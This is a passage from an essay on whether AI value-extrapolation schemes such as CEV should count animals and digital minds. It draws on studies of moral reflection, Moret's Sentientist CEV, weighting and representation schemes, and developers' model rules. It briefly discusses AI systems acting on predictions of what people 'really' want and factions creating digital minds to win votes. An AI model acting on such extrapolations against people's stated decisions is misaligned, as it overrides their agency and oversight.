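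Even if reflection widened everybody's concern, people might not come to want the same things. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever directions they take, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction can put them far apart. People have done little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement doesn't show that they would agree after much more of it. Some of that agreement is also about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal.

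The argument doesn't depend on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, reflection might lead everyone to them, but they could seem so strange that people wouldn't act on them. Someone might accept that a practice is wrong and carry on with it, or avoid an argument because they suspected it would make them stop. If there are no such truths, people with different starting points have little reason to reach the same answer. Two people could agree that the right aim is to maximise happiness but disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind to create.

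This objection applies more strongly to building a good future than to ending a cruel practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold, which they think requires agreement on many details. Ending cages for hens requires much less agreement, because people who disagree about the best kind of happiness can all object to a cage. Divergence is therefore a bigger problem in Case 2 than in Case 1, since in Case 2 the cosmopolitans must agree on how to spend their units.

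### Beings that people stopped caring about

Reflection could also make people abandon concern they already have. Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that people who believe the circle of moral concern has expanded overlook the beings it no longer includes. Ancient societies devoted much of their concern to gods, spirits and sacred places. They consulted oracles on matters of state and filled temples with gifts. Modern societies have given up almost all of this, and even most religious people now allow construction on sacred ground.

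Sacred animals lost their status too. Snakes were once among the most common of them, and Gwern asks whether they would consider themselves better off as ordinary animals in an expanded circle of moral concern. Cows in India might also lose their sacred status if the country abandoned Hinduism. Medieval courts put insects and rats on trial, and acquitted some of them.

One reply is that gods don't exist, so nobody was harmed when people stopped caring about them. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who says we wouldn't call a man humane for no longer setting mousetraps if he stopped because he believed there were no mice in the house. The man has only changed his mind about the facts. *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, a summary of Gwern's essay with comments, similarly treats gods as a case where people no longer believe there is anything to care about.

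But people could make the same judgment about a being that does exist. Suppose that, after long reflection, most people concluded that digital minds have no experiences. They would see this as correcting a mistake, just as atheists do when they stop making offerings. If they were wrong, they could create and mistreat digital minds on a vast scale without thinking they had become less compassionate. Jacobs and colleagues' findings make this more worrying, since people who benefited from digital workers would have a similar motive to deny that those workers had minds.

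Extrapolation could also remove protections that some animals have now, even if it increased cosmopolitan concern overall. For example, someone who protects cows for religious reasons might stop if reflection changed their religion. Cows can suffer whether or not they are sacred, so they would be worse off unless the same reflection made that person care about their welfare.

### How design choices could settle the answer

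Reflection could widen or narrow concern, so the result may depend on when the AI stops it. Suppose that in each round of reflection, 2% of the people who are indifferent come to care about non-humans, and 1% of those who care stop. Starting from the 10% in the running example, the share who care rises towards two-thirds, but it doesn't pass half until round 41. If the AI stops after 30 rounds, 44% care and a majority vote keeps the harmful practice. If it stops after 50, 54% care and the practice ends. With the two rates reversed, the share never exceeds a third. Designers who knew the rates would in effect be choosing the result when they chose a stopping point, but without knowing the rates they couldn't predict it.

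It also matters whether people reflect alone or together. Suppose an AI sorts the 100 people into ten random groups of ten, and everyone adopts the view that most of their group held at the start. It is very unlikely that any group will have a cosmopolitan majority, so concern for non-humans will almost certainly disappear. If a single cosmopolitan can instead persuade a whole group, about two-thirds of the groups will come to care about non-humans, because that is the chance that a group contains at least one cosmopolitan.

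Reflecting alone would avoid this pressure but create other choices for the designer. Forethought expects that advanced AI could run billions of simulated reflections for each person, with different starting points and methods. If 60% of someone's simulated selves came to care about hens and 40% didn't, the designer would have to decide whether to count that person as a cosmopolitan, as six-tenths of one, or as someone with no settled view. If everyone's simulated selves split this way, counting each person by the majority would make the population unanimous.

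People might also refuse to reflect. Forethought suspects that most people today would find open-ended moral reflection confusing or pointless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see their idealised self as an unwelcome stranger. In one of its examples, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that you would spend the money on someone else after countless years of ethical reflection. A good argument might also fail to persuade you if you needed a million years of thought to appreciate it. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

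Others might agree to reflect only if the process never questioned their religion, their environmentalism or their belief that biological humans come first. Yudkowsky's definition seems to allow this, because he wrote that people's wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". A person who wanted an extrapolation that always put humans first might therefore get one.

The right to refuse reflection could decide the outcome in Case 1. If 60 of the 90 indifferent people declined to reflect and the other 30 all came to care, the practice would survive a majority vote by 60 to 40. If the AI extrapolated the 60 anyway and predicted that they would come to care too, it would end the practice on behalf of people who had refused to reflect. That might be right, but it would be hard to reconcile with the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them.

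### What an hour of argument does to students

Nobody can observe idealised reflection, but researchers can test whether arguments change people's views. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, to one of two topics. One group read Rachels's article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity. In a questionnaire sent about a week later, 43% of the first group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the second.

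The researchers also had campus dining records for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat, and stayed at 52% in the other. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change in what students bought, while Cokelet and Singer had expected a substantial one. The design had some weaknesses. The researchers couldn't fully randomise the groups, and everyone who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian who had volunteered for the topic.

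*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) reports a second study, of 730 students who all studied meat ethics, with teachers who had a variety of diets. Among students who answered questionnaires both before and after the class, agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Students' views shifted even when their teacher had told them that he or she wasn't vegetarian. About half the students also watched an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms, but it made no detectable difference to their opinions. This suggests that reading and discussion can change people's minds without shocking images.

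Meat's share of these students' purchases fell from 30% to 23%, while it hardly changed in a comparison group. But the researchers had purchase records for only 113 of the 730 students, and the share fell more among those who had seen the film.

The study also showed how much a group can matter. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another. One teacher reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

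Feltz and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with 267 students and a classroom study with 208. Most of the materials they tested, including two philosophy papers, weakened students' justifications for eating animals relative to a control group, but none measurably changed how much meat, dairy and eggs students said they ate.

The laboratory results also depended on when the researchers asked. Immediately after the session, students defended eating meat more strongly than before. On a seven-point scale, their justifications rose from 4.3 to 5.0 among those who had only watched a video about making coffee, and from 4.2 to 4.6 among those who had read Rachels. A week later the scores had fallen to 4.1 and 3.8, below where they began. Being questioned about meat seems to have made people defensive at first. Anyone who extrapolated the students' views only an hour ahead would have concluded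 that reflection makes people less concerned about animals.

Trials of other ways to change people's diets have mostly been discouraging. In *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) tested a 20-minute documentary in three experiments and found that it greatly changed what people intended to eat, but not what they ate. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* summarises a meta-analysis by Green, Smith and Mathur, who concluded that no message or method has been well validated for reducing consumption of meat and animal products. *Can we do useful meta-analysis?* reports that two outside evaluations of that work identified important limitations.

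For extrapolation, however, a change in opinion matters more than a change in diet, because CEV would act on what people want. If someone sincerely wants factory farming to end but keeps buying its products out of habit, the AI could end it for them. The rise from 37% to 54% is therefore the more relevant result, and it is large for a single reading and a class.

The study is still weak evidence about idealised reflection. The researchers chose a topic on which they thought students' opinions were unstable, and assigned a reading on only one side of it, though teachers presented both sides in class. The students had also reflected only a little, which Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison would put at ten metres of a hundred-mile walk, and nobody knows what they would conclude after much more reflection. Even when people agree that a practice is unethical, we don't know how much weight they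 would put on ending it.

Some changes in diet have nothing to do with concern for animals. In a UK experiment reported in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025), 72.7% of students who saw a video about the environment chose a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 29.4% of a control group. Jalil and others taught American economics students about meat's effects on health and the climate. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the meat share of those students' purchases fell from 58% to 54%, then returned to about its earlier level by the end of the year. People who replace beef with chicken for the climate's sake may even harm more animals, because it takes many more chickens than cattle to produce the same amount of meat.

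### What philosophers conclude

Professional philosophers have reflected for much longer than an hour. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) describe a "booster view" on which philosophical reflection leads people to moral truths they would otherwise miss, perhaps including that eating meat is bad. If so, ethicists should oppose eating meat more than other academics do.

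Ethicists are more critical of eating meat than other professors are, at least in what they say. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked US professors to rate "regularly eating the meat of mammals such as beef or pork" on a scale from morally bad to morally good. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* reports that 60% of 196 ethicists rated it as bad, compared with 45% of 206 other philosophers and under 20% of 168 professors in other subjects. About 60% of the professors they contacted responded, according to Schwitzgebel's own account, also titled *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* (2009).

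The professors' meals differed much less than their beliefs about eating meat. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2013), also by Schwitzgebel, reports that 37% of ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their previous evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors outside philosophy. As with the students, this gap between belief and behaviour isn't a serious problem for extrapolation, which would use their beliefs.

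It is unclear whether philosophy changed the ethicists' minds. People who already worry about animals may be more likely to study ethics, so the survey could show the same difference even if reflection had no effect. Philosophers also read many of the same books and argue with one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who had reflected separately. The student experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but they cover a much shorter period of reflection.

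Long reflection hasn't produced a consensus either. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world. One question was whether it is permissible to eat animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 48% accepted or leaned towards the view that both are permissible, while 26% thought it permissible to eat animal products such as eggs but not the animals themselves.

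Many of that 48% may still care about animals. The question didn't mention factory farming, and a philosopher might accept eating an animal that had lived well while objecting strongly to keeping one in a cage. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a widespread consensus among philosophers who write about the subject that the typical North American should eat less factory-farmed meat, though those writers may have chosen the subject because they already cared about animals. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that everyone who thinks hard about animals will agree with Singer.

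### People who deliberate together

Citizens' assemblies come closer to the idea of growing up together. Organisers choose members of the public to reflect the wider population, then give them several weekends to hear evidence and discuss it before they vote. This avoids some of the selection problem with philosophers, since professional interest in the subject isn't why people join.

The relevant examples concern animals only indirectly. Climate Assembly UK, which six House of Commons committees commissioned, brought together 108 people in 2020. Its members supported cutting the amount of meat and dairy people eat by 20% to 40%, and preferred voluntary change to compulsion. But their task was to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, so they could have reached the same conclusion without caring about animals.

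Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss went further in one respect when it recommended in 2023 changing the constitution to give nature its own rights. So ordinary people can be willing, after deliberation, to protect something besides humans for its own sake. But rights for nature may protect species and habitats without helping individual animals, and the deep ecologists Tomasik describes would welcome such rights as a way to preserve the wild, including the suffering in it.

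The conclusions of citizens' assemblies depend on what the organisers ask and whom they invite to speak, much as the results of an extrapolation would depend on its designers. A closer test of reflection would have a representative group spend several weekends discussing whether hens should be kept in cages, with evidence from both farmers and animal advocates. If the organisers polled the members after each weekend and again a year later, they could see whether opinions were still changing when the discussion stopped.

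## Giving non-humans direct standing

Reflection might not make most people care about hens, so designers could give non-humans standing of their own instead of relying on human concern. Suppose Case 1 of the running example had no cosmopolitans, and each of the 100 people put 0.01 of their concern on keeping the harmful practice, for a total of 1.0. If the procedure also counted hens, and each hen put 0.50 on ending the practice, three hens would be enough to end it (1.5 against 1.0).

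Direct standing appeals to people who worry about animals because it would count animals' interests in their own right. Others find the idea alarming for the same reason, since a single farm can hold thousands of hens, and the interests of so many animals could outweigh those of people.

### Sentientist CEV

Moret's proposal, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV), would have an AI do what all present and future sentient beings would agree they want if they had much longer to think in better conditions. The extrapolation base would therefore include hens, fish, many invertebrates and any digital minds that can suffer. Moret would include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because even a chance of harming someone is a reason for care.

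The AI would treat a squirrel much as CEV treats a person. It would build a detailed model of the squirrel's mind, extrapolate the model's wishes and combine them with everyone else's. The AI would alter only the model, not the squirrel itself.

Moret argues that if it is possible to extrapolate humans' values, it should be possible to do the same for simpler minds. Squirrels can't reflect on their values, but humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either. He admits that we have no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want.

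That is a bigger difficulty than he allows. A person's existing beliefs and ideals limit where learning and reflection can lead. A squirrel has few of these, so any views on politics or distant galaxies attributed to its extended mind would come mostly from how the designers chose to extend it. The method is more reliable for wishes that squirrels already have, such as avoiding pain, and Moret's argument depends mainly on those.

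CEV extrapolates the wishes only of humans now alive, but under SCEV the AI would act at any moment on the extrapolated wishes of the beings that exist at that moment. Whenever new beings came into existence, it would add their wishes and work out again what to do.

Moret contrasts this with a simpler rule, under which the AI would choose whatever best satisfied everyone who would exist afterwards. In a world of 100 humans, an AI following that rule could create 10,000 digital minds that only want a light to stay on. Leaving the light on would then fully satisfy 99% of the population, even if all the humans were miserable. Under SCEV, the beings who already existed would decide whether to create those minds, knowing that the new minds would then count too.

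This stops the AI from creating easily satisfied voters, but it may not stop a faction from creating allies. If 60 of the 100 people wanted to dominate the other 40 permanently, they could support creating thousands of minds that agreed with them. A rule requiring broad agreement would block the plan, but a majority vote would not.

### Extrapolating only men, or only one chief executive

Moret compares CEV with his men-only version and with one that extrapolates only the values of the chief executive of the company that built the AI. After enough reflection, the chief executive might care about everyone else as much as about himself. Most people would still reject this version, because nothing would protect them if he didn't. Hens and digital minds are in the same position under CEV, which protects them only if the people whose values it extrapolates care about them enough after reflection.

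*Moral Alignment* proposes that AI should be a positive force for all sentient beings. A commenter on the essay made a similar comparison, writing that counting humans but not animals is like counting only Americans and hoping they care about foreigners.

These comparisons show that hoping for other people's kindness is a poor safeguard, but they are less convincing as an argument for giving hens a vote. Women left out of a men-only procedure have views about how to run the world, and hens don't. Excluding hens deprives them of protection, which designers might be able to provide in another way.

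### The risk of vast suffering

Moret's other argument for SCEV is that CEV could lead to far more suffering than there has been in all of Earth's history. If extrapolated humans cared little about non-humans, an AI might spread wildlife to other planets because people find nature beautiful, or carry microbes there by accident. It might run detailed simulations of natural history for research, or cruel ones for entertainment. It might build its own software out of parts that feel pain, if pain were as useful for controlling behaviour as it has been in evolution.

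It would be harder to make humans suffer on this scale. Digital minds may be easy to copy, and wild animals reproduce without anyone's help. Humans in such conditions would try to take control or stop having children. They could also tell others they were suffering, whereas an AI might not realise that a strange digital mind was in pain.

Under SCEV, people might still start such a project, but its victims would join the extrapolation base as soon as they existed. Moret thinks their wish not to suffer would be so strong that the AI would almost certainly stop the project.

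His argument doesn't require disaster to be likely. Suppose a good future is worth 1, and CEV has a 1% chance of an outcome 1,000 times as bad as that future is good. The risk then lowers CEV's expected value by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, ten times what the good future is worth.

Moret himself discusses possible accidents with SCEV, and the same arithmetic applies to them. An AI that valued digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and fail to notice that many were suffering. An error might also reverse the AI's goal, making it do the opposite of what all sentient beings wanted. Nobody knows the real figures, but if SCEV cut the original risk from 1% to 0.1% and added a 1% risk of an equally bad accident, the total risk would rise to 1.1%.

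Moret also worries that if some decision-makers strongly preferred CEV, campaigning for SCEV could provoke a backlash that left non-humans worse off. He concludes that there would be very strong reasons to choose SCEV if it could succeed, but leaves open whether anyone should attempt it.

One reader of *Moral Alignment* doubted that developers could give an AI such values directly. Developers might first have to align the AI with humans, who could then ask it to care about all sentient life. That may be easier to build, but non-humans would again depend on whether humans chose to ask.

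### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky considered the question on Arbital, where he gave three replies to people who want CEV to extrapolate all mammals.

He pointed out that we could be wrong to think mammals matter. If we should care about them, extrapolated humans would realise this and protect them. If extrapolated humans decided otherwise, then on his view it wasn't right to include mammals, and including them from the start would have made a mistake permanent.

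This relies on his theory that what is right for a person is what their extrapolated self would want. Someone who thinks a hen's pain is bad regardless of what humans conclude has no reason to accept that theory. Leaving mammals out could also make a mistake permanent, and its victims would have no way to correct it.

Yudkowsky also warned that extrapolated animals might want terrible things. In his example, they outvote the humans and choose to become "God-Emperors" who rule over other, suffering animals. A commenter on *Moral Alignment* asked whether anyone would prefer a CEV based half on humans and half on spiders, which seem to value a world full of prey dissolving in webs.

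Moret answers that the prey would count too. If ten spiders each put 0.9 of their concern on hunting, and 1,000 flies each put 0.9 on not being eaten, the total is 900 for the flies and 9 for the spiders. But in both CEV and SCEV, the AI is supposed to act where wishes cohere, and these wishes directly conflict. If the AI leaves such conflicts alone, spiders will keep eating flies. Moret's answer therefore works only if strong wishes can override this kind of conflict.

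Yudkowsky's remaining reply, about fairness, is that people who want animals protected can use some of their own influence for that, as in the bargaining cases, and that the programmers have no particular reason to favour them over people who don't care. Moret objects that this covers only fairness among humans. Democratic theorists often hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to have those interests represented, and an AI's decisions would affect hens.

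The reply about fairness matters most because, as Yudkowsky admits, the other two would also justify leaving out most humans. The people building the AI could say that they might be wrong to extrapolate everyone else, and that if leaving others out was a mistake, their own extrapolated selves would correct it. They could also say that they care about other people's welfare but fear what those people's extrapolated selves would want.

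Yudkowsky recognised that the contributors' veto, his safeguard in the "selfish bastards" case, could also guard against a horrible result from including animals. When he asked himself why the project shouldn't try including them first, he fell back on the point that it doesn't need animals' cooperation.

### The coalition that has to agree

Animals such as hens don't fund an AI project, permit it or get angry with people who try to take over the world. Yudkowsky wanted coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to be a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without much negotiation because it stands out, as "every living human counts equally" does.

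A commenter on *Moral Alignment* argued more bluntly that a place in CEV depends only on whom you have to coordinate with to build the AI, not on moral status. Another commenter imagined each group insisting on its own addition. Mormons would want God's preferences to count, environmentalists the trees', and others those of their ancestors or of future people. If nobody would join without their own addition, there would be no agreement, and the most powerful people would get their way.

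This is a serious practical argument, but it doesn't clearly support equal votes for all humans. A third commenter thought a real negotiation would be between a few powerful people, who would give themselves much more weight than everyone else.

It also doesn't explain why Yudkowsky includes infants and uncontacted tribes, who can neither help nor obstruct the project. His reasons are that ignoring powerless living people seems "jerkish", that they will live in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple.

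Most of these reasons apply to animals as well. Hens could also live in that future, and people who love animals might take offence on their behalf. Moret argues that excluding a powerless animal is just as unfair as excluding a powerless human, and that earlier generations would have found it natural to exclude many humans. Including only humans is simpler, because people agree much more about who is human than about who is sentient. But extrapolating a single person would be simpler still, as Moret points out, and nobody thinks its simplicity makes it fair.

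The coalition argument therefore works better as a prediction than as a moral defence. If enough people would refuse to support an AI that gave hens standing, insisting on it could destroy the agreement and leave hens with nothing. There is little evidence about how people would react. The Earth Species Project reported strong survey support for giving animals a say in democratic decisions, but respondents didn't have to give anything up.

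The argument also has the strange consequence that the coalition would have to include an AI system powerful enough to obstruct the project, even if the system felt nothing, but would still exclude hens, however much they suffered.

### Counting animals and copied minds

If we gave non-humans standing, we would still have to decide how much each of them counts. Suppose the 100 people in the running example share their society with 1,000 hens. All the hens want the practice to end, and in Case 2 they want resources spent on non-human welfare.

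| Who counts | Case 1, majority vote | Case 2, Nash solution, units for non-humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | Practice continues, 90 to 10 | 10 |
| Humans and hens equally | Practice ends, 1,010 to 90 | About 92 |
| Each hen as 1/100 of a human | Practice continues, 90 to 20 | About 18 |
| Humans, plus 20 seats for the hens' representatives | Practice continues, 90 to 30 | 25 |
| Humans only, with a fixed ban on the practice | Practice ends without a vote | 10 |

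Giving each being one vote would put the hens in control of everything, and insects far outnumber hens. *Moral Value for Sentient Animals* argues that such a scheme would be extremely hard to make workable. A discussion of the essay mentions an estimate of 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for every human.

Designers could weight each being by its capacity for welfare, meaning how much better or worse its life can go. An ant has roughly a millionth as many synapses (connections between nerve cells) as a human. If designers used that fraction as the ant's weight, all ants together would still count for 2.5 times as much as humanity. Multiplying by a 10% chance that ants can feel anything would reduce their total weight to a quarter of humanity's.

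Synapse count is only one possible measure, and nobody knows whether it tracks welfare. Literary Hub's *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle* asks whether a few elephants or millions of ants have more to lose, and whether it would matter if some of them were made of silicon. Weighting by capacity also wouldn't necessarily keep humans in charge. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on the subject, raises the possibility that insects could together outweigh humanity, and that a single AI system might have interests that outweigh a human's.

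In Case 1, the weight given to each hen could decide the outcome. If there were no cosmopolitans and each of the 1,000 hens put 0.50 of its concern on ending the practice, summing everyone's concern would favor ending it only if a hen counted for more than 1/500 of a human. Those who choose the weight may eat eggs, and people tend to deny minds to the animals they eat.

Weights could also give the AI a reason to replace some beings with others. Suppose a human needs as many resources as ten million ants but counts for only a million times as much as one ant. An AI maximizing weighted welfare could get ten times more of it from the same resources by replacing humans with ants.

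Some readers of *Moral Alignment* similarly worried that an AI might care so much about shrimp that it would eliminate humans. The essay's defenders replied that killing humans wouldn't be good for all sentient beings. That is true if the AI may never make anyone worse off, but this rule would also prevent it from ending the practice in Case 1, because each of the 90 would lose a small benefit.

Digital minds make counting harder because people could create them to win votes. Suppose one of the 90 makes 2,000 copies of a digital assistant that shares his taste for cheap eggs. The practice would then survive by 2,090 votes to 1,010, even with each hen having a vote.

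A comment on *Moral Value for Sentient Animals* proposes counting copies only once. If all ants were copies of each other, 20 quadrillion would count as one. A reply objected that ants belong to more than 12,000 species, and that two random ants are physically and genetically less alike than two random humans. Counting copies once would do more to limit the combined weight of the 2,000 assistants, unless their owner gave each slightly different memories. It would also imply that torturing a million identical minds is no worse than torturing one.

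Designers could avoid that implication by counting votes separately from welfare. The 2,000 assistants might share their owner's single vote, while any suffering each one felt would count in full. Nobody could then gain votes by copying minds, though someone could still gain leverage by creating minds and threatening to hurt them. A mistreated assistant would also have no vote of its own, so its protection would depend on how well the procedure measured its suffering.

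### Human representatives for animals

Political theorists have considered a similar problem in democracies. *The open society and its animals* (Vink, 2019) discusses reserving seats in parliament for animals' representatives, appointing an animal ombudsman, or setting up an animal welfare committee that might have a veto.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that if someone has no will of their own and can't judge how well they are doing, others can take care of them, as parents do with children, but can't represent them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg saw no logical reason why a representative must receive instructions, since lawyers and trustees already act for small children. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, writing about future generations, thought representatives only need to make better-than-random judgments about what would be good for those they represent.

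Vink therefore favours trustees, who use their own judgment about what is good for the animals. A trustee only needs to know what helps or harms a squirrel, not what it would think after centuries of reflection. Extrapolating animals' wishes, the demanding part of SCEV, might then be unnecessary.

Trustees for animals can abuse their power. Politicians share many interests with their voters, who can remove them at the next election. A hen can't vote out her trustee, who shares few of her interests and might eat eggs. Animals' interests also conflict with each other, so a trustee for cats and a trustee for mice would often disagree.

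Seats alone may not achieve much, either. In the table, giving the hens' representatives 20 seats raises the non-humans' share from 10 units to 25 under the Nash solution, but doesn't change the vote on the practice. The representatives would need 81 seats to win that vote with the ten cosmopolitans on their side. A committee with a veto could block a new cruel practice, but couldn't end one that was already legal.

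In the moral parliament, designers could create delegates that care only about hens, which would remove the motive for corruption. The designers would still have to decide what those delegates believe is good for a hen and how many seats to give them.

### A floor that no vote can remove

Vink doubts that changing political institutions alone would be enough, and also considers legal protection, such as fundamental rights for animals or a constitutional commitment to their welfare. For an AI, the equivalent could be rules that people's combined values can't override, such as a ban on torturing any being that is probably sentient.

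A floor of this kind avoids much of the counting problem. In Case 1, it would end the practice whether there were three hens or three billion, and copying digital minds wouldn't weaken it. It could also protect non-humans from people who badly wanted to hurt them, which bargaining does little to prevent. Yudkowsky objects to programmers who keep adjusting CEV until they like its answers. His objection applies less to one rule fixed in advance, though the people who chose the rule would still be imposing their own judgment.

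Depending on its details, a floor of minimum protections for non-humans could protect too little or require too much. A ban on cages might leave hens in crowded sheds, and a list of protected animals might leave out digital minds. A duty to prevent all suffering would require too much, because the AI would have to intervene against every predator and parasite. A prohibition on deliberate cruelty and harmful farming would be narrower, but might not protect a digital mind whose distress nobody recognised.

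A floor also doesn't secure anything above the minimum. In Case 2, non-humans would still get only the 10 units that cosmopolitans could bargain for.

### What developers write into their models' rules

Developers of current AI systems could take a smaller step than giving animals votes. In *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals* (2025), Yip Fai Tse, Moret, Soenke Ziesche and Peter Singer argue that developers should align AI systems with at least a basic concern for animal welfare. Companies would most naturally include this concern in the documents that set out how their models should behave.

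OpenAI's Model Spec is built around what humans want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, names five core values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model helping to manage a farm might interpret "those affected" to include the hens, or to mean only people.

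The revised Spec also warns against acting on extrapolated wishes. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that models undermine human agency when they privately decide what someone "really" wants or what future society should choose. A model may help people reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. If it predicted that a farmer would decide to free his hens after long reflection, it could raise the subject with him, but it shouldn't act as if he had already agreed.

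OpenAI says it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But letting users' wishes determine how animals are treated is also a moral decision, and animals, unlike users, can't object to how a model treats them.

Anthropic relies more on its model's judgment, and it addresses *Claude's Constitution* mainly to Claude itself. *Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic generally prefers broad principles to specific rules, so that Claude can handle new situations, but keeps "hard constraints" for some especially high-stakes behaviours. Under a principle about animal welfare, Claude would weigh hens' suffering against other considerations, while a hard constraint would forbid cruelty regardless of them. Neither would guarantee good behaviour,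 since Anthropic acknowledges that training may not always make Claude live up to the constitution.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives animals or the public a vote on the rules for its AI. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets its boundaries. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that Anthropic's constitution gives final authority to the company's own decision-making processes. Businesses that build products with Claude rank below Anthropic, followed by the people who use those products.

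Anthropic expects to revise its constitution, possibly in important ways. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic promise to consult both its philosopher Amanda Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and to say publicly if it overrides either of them. That would give an AI system a modest say in its own rules, but Anthropic could not consult animals such as hens in the same way.

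A developer that wrote protection for animals into its AI's rules might go further than the public had asked, since none of the 75 principles from Anthropic's 2023 public exercise mentioned animals. The protection could help hens even if most people were indifferent to them, but it would depend on the values of the few people who write the rules, and their successors could remove it.
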